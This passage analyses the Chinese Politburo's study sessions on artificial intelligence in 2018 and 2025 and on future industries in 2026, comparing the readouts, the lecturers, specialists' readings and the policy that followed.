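The October 2021 session was broader again. CCAS's *Politburo Discusses Digital Economy at Its Monthly 'Study Session' on October 18*, a summary by an Indian research centre, reports that Xi called for new digital infrastructure and the use of internet technology throughout traditional industries. He also wanted officials to investigate monopolies and unfair competition and to tighten tax inspection. The session followed policy on monopolies, since the competition regulator had fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April, but it preceded the State Council's five-year plan for the digital economy, which came out in January 2022.

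The session of 30 January 2026 covered "future industries", which depend on technology still in the laboratory or only just reaching the market. *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), a note by the consultancy Trivium China, lists among them nuclear fusion and fault-tolerant quantum computing, in which machines can correct their own errors as they run. An official Chinese article that the newsletter Sinocism translated adds humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces that let people move a robotic arm by thought, and a factory that extracts a human blood protein from rice.

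The lecturer, Yu Xiaohui, works at the industry ministry's research academy, which studies telecommunications and digital policy. Under an earlier name, the academy also supplied one of the two lecturers for the 2007 session on the internet. Fusion and biotechnology are well outside its field. The organisers seem to have wanted someone who could discuss industrial planning across the whole group, which made a ministry researcher a more natural choice than a laboratory scientist.

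Xi told the members that industries of the future matter for gaining a competitive edge and taking the initiative in development, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026). He also called for steady progress. *China's Xi urges tailored, coordinated approach to bolster future industries* (2026), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, reports that officials were to consider national needs, local conditions and the maturity of each technology, and to connect the new industries with existing ones. Xi had raised a similar concern in July 2025, when he asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. When provinces all back the same industries, they waste money and end up with too many factories, so a session that promotes an industry can also be an attempt to stop officials from rushing into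 it.

The session's priorities were already in official policy, although Asia Society's newsletter *China 5* presented it as setting the tone for the five-year plan that began in 2026. In January 2024 the industry ministry and six other departments had issued guidelines on future industries, covering humanoid robots, quantum computers and brain-computer interfaces. In October 2025 the Central Committee's recommendations for the new plan named quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and sixth-generation mobile networks. The session came three months later, shortly before the legislature was due to consider the full plan. The quantum session in 2020 had also come near the end of drafting.

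The Party's journal *Qiushi* published the speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), in its eleventh issue of the year, about four months after the session. Xi began by saying that the session was meant to sum up China's recent progress, analyse trends abroad and think about how to develop these industries. Hu's lecturers used to cover much the same material as the first two.

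The only kind of AI that the October 2025 recommendations included among the future industries was embodied AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot. The rest came under a separate programme, "AI Plus", for spreading AI through the economy. By 2026 the leadership was treating most AI as something for industries to adopt now, and it had already devoted two sessions to the subject.

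## The artificial intelligence sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo first studied AI on 31 October 2018, when the government already had a detailed policy on it. The State Council had issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

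Five days before the session, the legislature's Standing Committee heard its own lecture on AI, which CCAS's *NPC STANDING COMMITTEE HAS STUDY SESSION ON AI* dates to 26 October. The speaker was Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The text of his lecture is public, unlike those of the Politburo lectures, so it is the best evidence of what senior officials were hearing about AI that week.

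In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) called AI a double-edged sword. He described a "devil camp" that considered it more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and cited a report by OpenAI, Oxford, Cambridge and others on malicious uses of AI. He said machines could beat people at single tasks, but general AI was still in its starting phase. He called all-round human-level intelligence the field's "grand ultimate goal", though he said unrealistic targets had caused several slumps. He also wanted China to develop its own core technology and, according to CCAS, to supply AI to poorer regions of Asia, Africa and South America.

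By the second session, on 25 April 2025, China had a company that rivalled the leading American AI companies. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, had released two strong models in December 2024 and January 2025. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to such chips. Ten days before the session, the chip maker Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier limits.

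At its ordinary meeting the same day, the Politburo discussed the economy and American tariffs. *Stabilization and ‘Struggle’*, an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, highlights the meeting's mention of an "international economy and trade struggle" and treats the AI session as part of the same response to the United States.

An anonymous author in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, thinks DeepSeek is the obvious reason for the April 2025 session, since about three months of preparation beginning in January would end in April. That is plausible, but none of the organisers has confirmed it. The author also suggests a pattern in which each session came about two and a half years after a famous AI event, the first after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and the second after the launch of ChatGPT. The article dates the Go match to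 November 2016, but it took place in March of that year. The gaps are therefore 31 and 29 months, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

### Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning

Gao Wen, who lectured at the 2018 session, was a Peking University professor known mainly for his work on video compression. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), which contains the full readout, notes that he also sat on a committee formed that year to help implement the national AI plan. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which ChinaTalk describes as associated with the military.

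Zheng Nanning, who lectured at the 2025 session, works on computer vision and pattern recognition and is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. He earned his doctorate at Keio University in Japan in the early 1980s. He was later a chief scientist in the 863 Program, a long-running state programme for advanced technology, and set up one of China's first undergraduate courses in AI. In recent years he has moved towards robotics, and in 2023 he gave a talk on embodied AI.

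### The two readouts compared

Two full translations of the 2025 readout differ on an important sentence, in which Xi admits to weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, omits it, while CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* includes it alongside the Chinese text. The table compares the main points of the 2025 and 2018 sessions.

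| Subject | 31 October 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | State and trends of AI development | Strengthening the development and supervision of AI |
| Purpose | The initiative in global scientific competition; higher productivity | An advantage in AI; the initiative in both development and governance |
| Self-reliance | Core technologies in China's own hands | High-end chips, basic software and a system of both under Chinese control |
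| Applications | Industry, public services, government decisions, smart cities, public security | Industry, new sectors, scientific research |
| Data and computing | Plentiful data; "intelligent" infrastructure | Plentiful data, to be shared more openly; coordinated building of computing power |
| Talent | Training of specialists | AI education at every level of schooling and for the general public |
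| Risk and law | "Potential risks"; research on law and ethics; new rules | "Unprecedented" risks; faster rule-making; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Other countries | Competition | Cooperation, help for developing countries, global rules |

Much of the 2025 speech repeated the 2018 one. Xi again called AI a strategic technology driving a new scientific and industrial revolution, asked for breakthroughs in "theories, methods, tools", and counted China's data and large market as advantages. Both times he wanted AI to be safe (or "secure", since the Chinese word covers both), reliable and controllable.

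Xi's remarks on self-reliance became more specific. In 2018 he spoke of "critical and core technologies" without naming chips, although Washington had cut ZTE off from American suppliers that spring. In 2025 he put chips and basic software first, and called for hardware and software that work together without depending on foreign suppliers. He also gave more detail on government support, listing intellectual property, taxes, state purchasing and access to facilities as tools.

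The 2025 readout has no equivalent to the long passage in the 2018 readout on using AI in schools, hospitals, housing, care for the elderly and domestic service, and then in government and public security. The applications it mentions are mostly industrial. Xi also did not repeat his 2018 instruction that cadres study the technology themselves. The new request in this area was for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research.

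Xi's description of the risks as "unprecedented" (*qian suo wei yu*, literally "never before encountered") attracted the most attention. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI write that the Chinese leadership had never described AI risks this way before. They also find it unusual for such a document to give safety a whole paragraph. But that paragraph contains two sentences, and the 2018 readout also had two sentences on risk and law, at the end of a paragraph on public services. The 2025 readout placed safety more prominently, and the passage made up a larger share of a shorter text but was hardly longer than in 2018.

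The phrase describing a system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response was new, but Wagner and Zhou trace similar mechanisms to ethics guidelines from 2021 and to the national emergency plan revised in February 2025. Tan had already used the word "unprecedented" in 2018, telling the legislators that AI's legal and ethical problems brought "unprecedented challenges" to the social order. The change in 2025 was that the General Secretary used such language and the Party published it.

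International cooperation is the only subject in the 2025 readout that has no counterpart in the 2018 one. Xi said that AI could be an "international public good". He wanted China to help developing countries and all parties to agree on global rules soon. The subject was new to the study sessions, but China had already promoted it elsewhere. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build AI capacity in July 2024.

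Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, also writing in the forum, thinks Xi borrowed "public good" from a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Venice in 2024. The ChinaTalk article considers some influence plausible but points out that the scientists called AI *safety* a global public good, because reducing the danger protects everyone. Xi applied the term to AI itself, in a passage about spreading the technology. The readout supports this objection. A government can offer its AI to other countries as a public good without accepting new limits on developing it at home.

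### What specialists made of the 2025 session

The contributors to DigiChina's forum disagree mainly about how far the session was aimed at the United States. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reads the passage on chips as a direct response to American policy and to the danger of falling behind on AI, which the leadership probably saw as an existential threat. He concludes that it was "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thinks China expects to compete by using AI throughout the economy, and sees no race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. The emphasis on applications in the readout's headline supports Loke's view, while Triolo's reading of the passage on chips is well founded. The two aims are compatible, since a country that wants AI in every factory needs a secure supply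 of chips.

Bill Bishop, who writes Sinocism, goes further and calls the session more evidence that the two countries had passed "the point of no return" in building separate AI systems, whatever Washington did about export controls. He considers it bad news for Nvidia in China and good news for Huawei, and sees the closing paragraph on cooperation as a clever answer to the AI Diffusion rule.

Later events partly support him. Washington dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect, and agreed in July to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, as one would expect if self-reliance had become a goal in its own right. But his claim fits chips better than models, because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, including Americans. Bishop also noticed that He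 Weidong, a Politburo member and senior general, was absent from the television footage, and took this as a sign that the general was in trouble. The Party announced his expulsion that October.

Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018, given how much the technology had changed. Wagner and Zhou similarly conclude that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position on safety. Singer saw more of a shift and expected regulation soon. Comparing the two readouts mostly supports Toner's view, except for the paragraphs on risk and cooperation.

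### Lecturers as evidence of concern about risk

The ChinaTalk author argues that the choice of lecturers also shows concern about AI risk, because both have spoken publicly about it. Gao co-wrote a paper on technical measures against the security risks of AGI. Zheng has warned that technology has caused disasters before and that the humanities and law must help manage AI. The author compares the pair with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI who have prominently warned about it.

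The argument fails for Gao because his paper appeared in 2021, three years after he was chosen. He may already have held such views in 2018, but his seat on the plan's advisory committee is a simpler explanation for the invitation. Advising the government may also have led him to the paper's subject.

Zheng did warn about AI before his lecture, but such warnings are common. He called AI a double-edged sword, as Tan did in 2018 in a lecture mostly about how to develop it. Toner draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Zheng's selection. She describes him as an old-school researcher outside the areas that are now booming, and takes this as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest developments.

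Xue Lan of Tsinghua University would also have been a more obvious choice than an engineer if the organisers wanted to emphasise risk. He had already lectured to the Politburo three times and headed the government's expert committee on AI governance. There is also no evidence for ChinaTalk's claim that Xi "hand-chose" either man, since the General Office and a ministry normally handle the selection. Xi's own remarks are better evidence of concern about risk.

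### Silence on artificial general intelligence

Neither readout mentions AGI. Toner notes that the 2025 readout also leaves out generative AI, large language models, reasoning models and agents. She suggests that the leaders did not want to focus on these newer issues, at least in public and perhaps in their own thinking. She adds that they were clearly aware of them, because Chinese agencies had been writing rules for generative AI.

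The readout's omission of AGI reveals little about the leaders' interest in it, because the readout also omits language models. These were the main reason for the excitement about AI in 2025, and DeepSeek's were probably one reason for the session. In the summary of its ordinary meeting of 28 April 2023, the Politburo had already called for taking the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

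The members may well have heard about the subject in the lecture too. Since at least 2016, Zheng has listed three great challenges for the field: machines that learn without a teacher, machines that perceive the world as people do, and machines with self-awareness and emotions. The third is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI. It is unknown whether he raised it in Zhongnanhai.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, also in the forum, thinks Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI as long as it is useful and has basic safeguards. The ChinaTalk article describes the session as ambiguous because it did not emphasize AGI but included a plan for the kind of computing power that pursuing AGI would need. The text supports the narrower conclusion that Xi did not make AGI a national goal and instead set goals for industry, chips and research.

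### After the 2025 session

Provincial leaders responded first. *Directing AI*, published by Lingua Sinica, which covers Chinese media, reports that officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions. Wang Hao, the Party secretary of Zhejiang, promised a new computing system and faster work on "AI Plus". Such public shows of loyalty are called *biaotai* in Chinese. These declarations followed from the session, but they are its least informative result because officials make them after most important speeches.

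"AI Plus" was already under way. Premier Li Qiang had announced it in March 2024, and the State Council published detailed guidelines on 26 August 2025. They aim for more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027. The guidelines do not mention the session, but they repeat Xi's list of China's advantages in data, industry and applications, his system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and his description of AI as an international public good.

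The same description opens the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, again without mentioning the session. Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference. This diplomacy began in 2023, so the session gave it a phrase rather than starting it. It continued in 2026, when Xi announced measures on 17 July to help developing countries build AI capacity, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). In October, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang invited a group of foreign executives and academics to support the new organisation, as Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports.

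Legislation moved more slowly than Xi's call to speed it up might suggest. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 had both included a draft AI law, but the plan for 2025, published less than three weeks after the session, mentioned only legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting research and computing power, improving ethical rules and strengthening the monitoring of risks. Officials had been revising the law since 2022, but the AI article entered the draft only in autumn 2025, so the session may have influenced it, though the article does not mention the session. Singer was therefore partly right to expect imminent regulation, and Wagner and Zhou had reason to doubt that the speech would speed up the work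 already planned.

Xi's wording is easiest to recognise in the Central Committee's October 2025 recommendations for the new five-year plan. They include AI Plus, the AI-led "paradigm shift" in research, and the four kinds of rules Xi had listed in April: laws, policies, standards for applications and ethical guidelines. They do not credit the session either. The drafting group had been working since early 2025, so the session and the recommendations were being prepared at the same time. The recommendations could have taken the wording from Xi's speech, or both could have drawn on the same internal drafts.

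AI remained on the Politburo's agenda in 2026. At its ordinary meeting on 30 July, the Politburo called for further work on AI Plus and "new forms" of the intelligent economy, according to Jiemian News, a Chinese business outlet. It also asked for a better system of AI governance, Harbin's state broadcaster reported. The study session that afternoon was on defence, and Xi called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technology, according to Xinhua's readout. Military uses do not appear in the readouts from the 2018 and 2025 AI sessions.

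The Politburo has not announced a third session on AI. People's Daily Online lists only one AI session, in April 2025, among the present Politburo's sessions up to April 2026, and the next published session was on defence. The closest topic since April 2025 was future industries, which include embodied AI, in January 2026. Either of the unreported sessions, the 13th and the 26th, could have been on AI, but nothing published suggests that.
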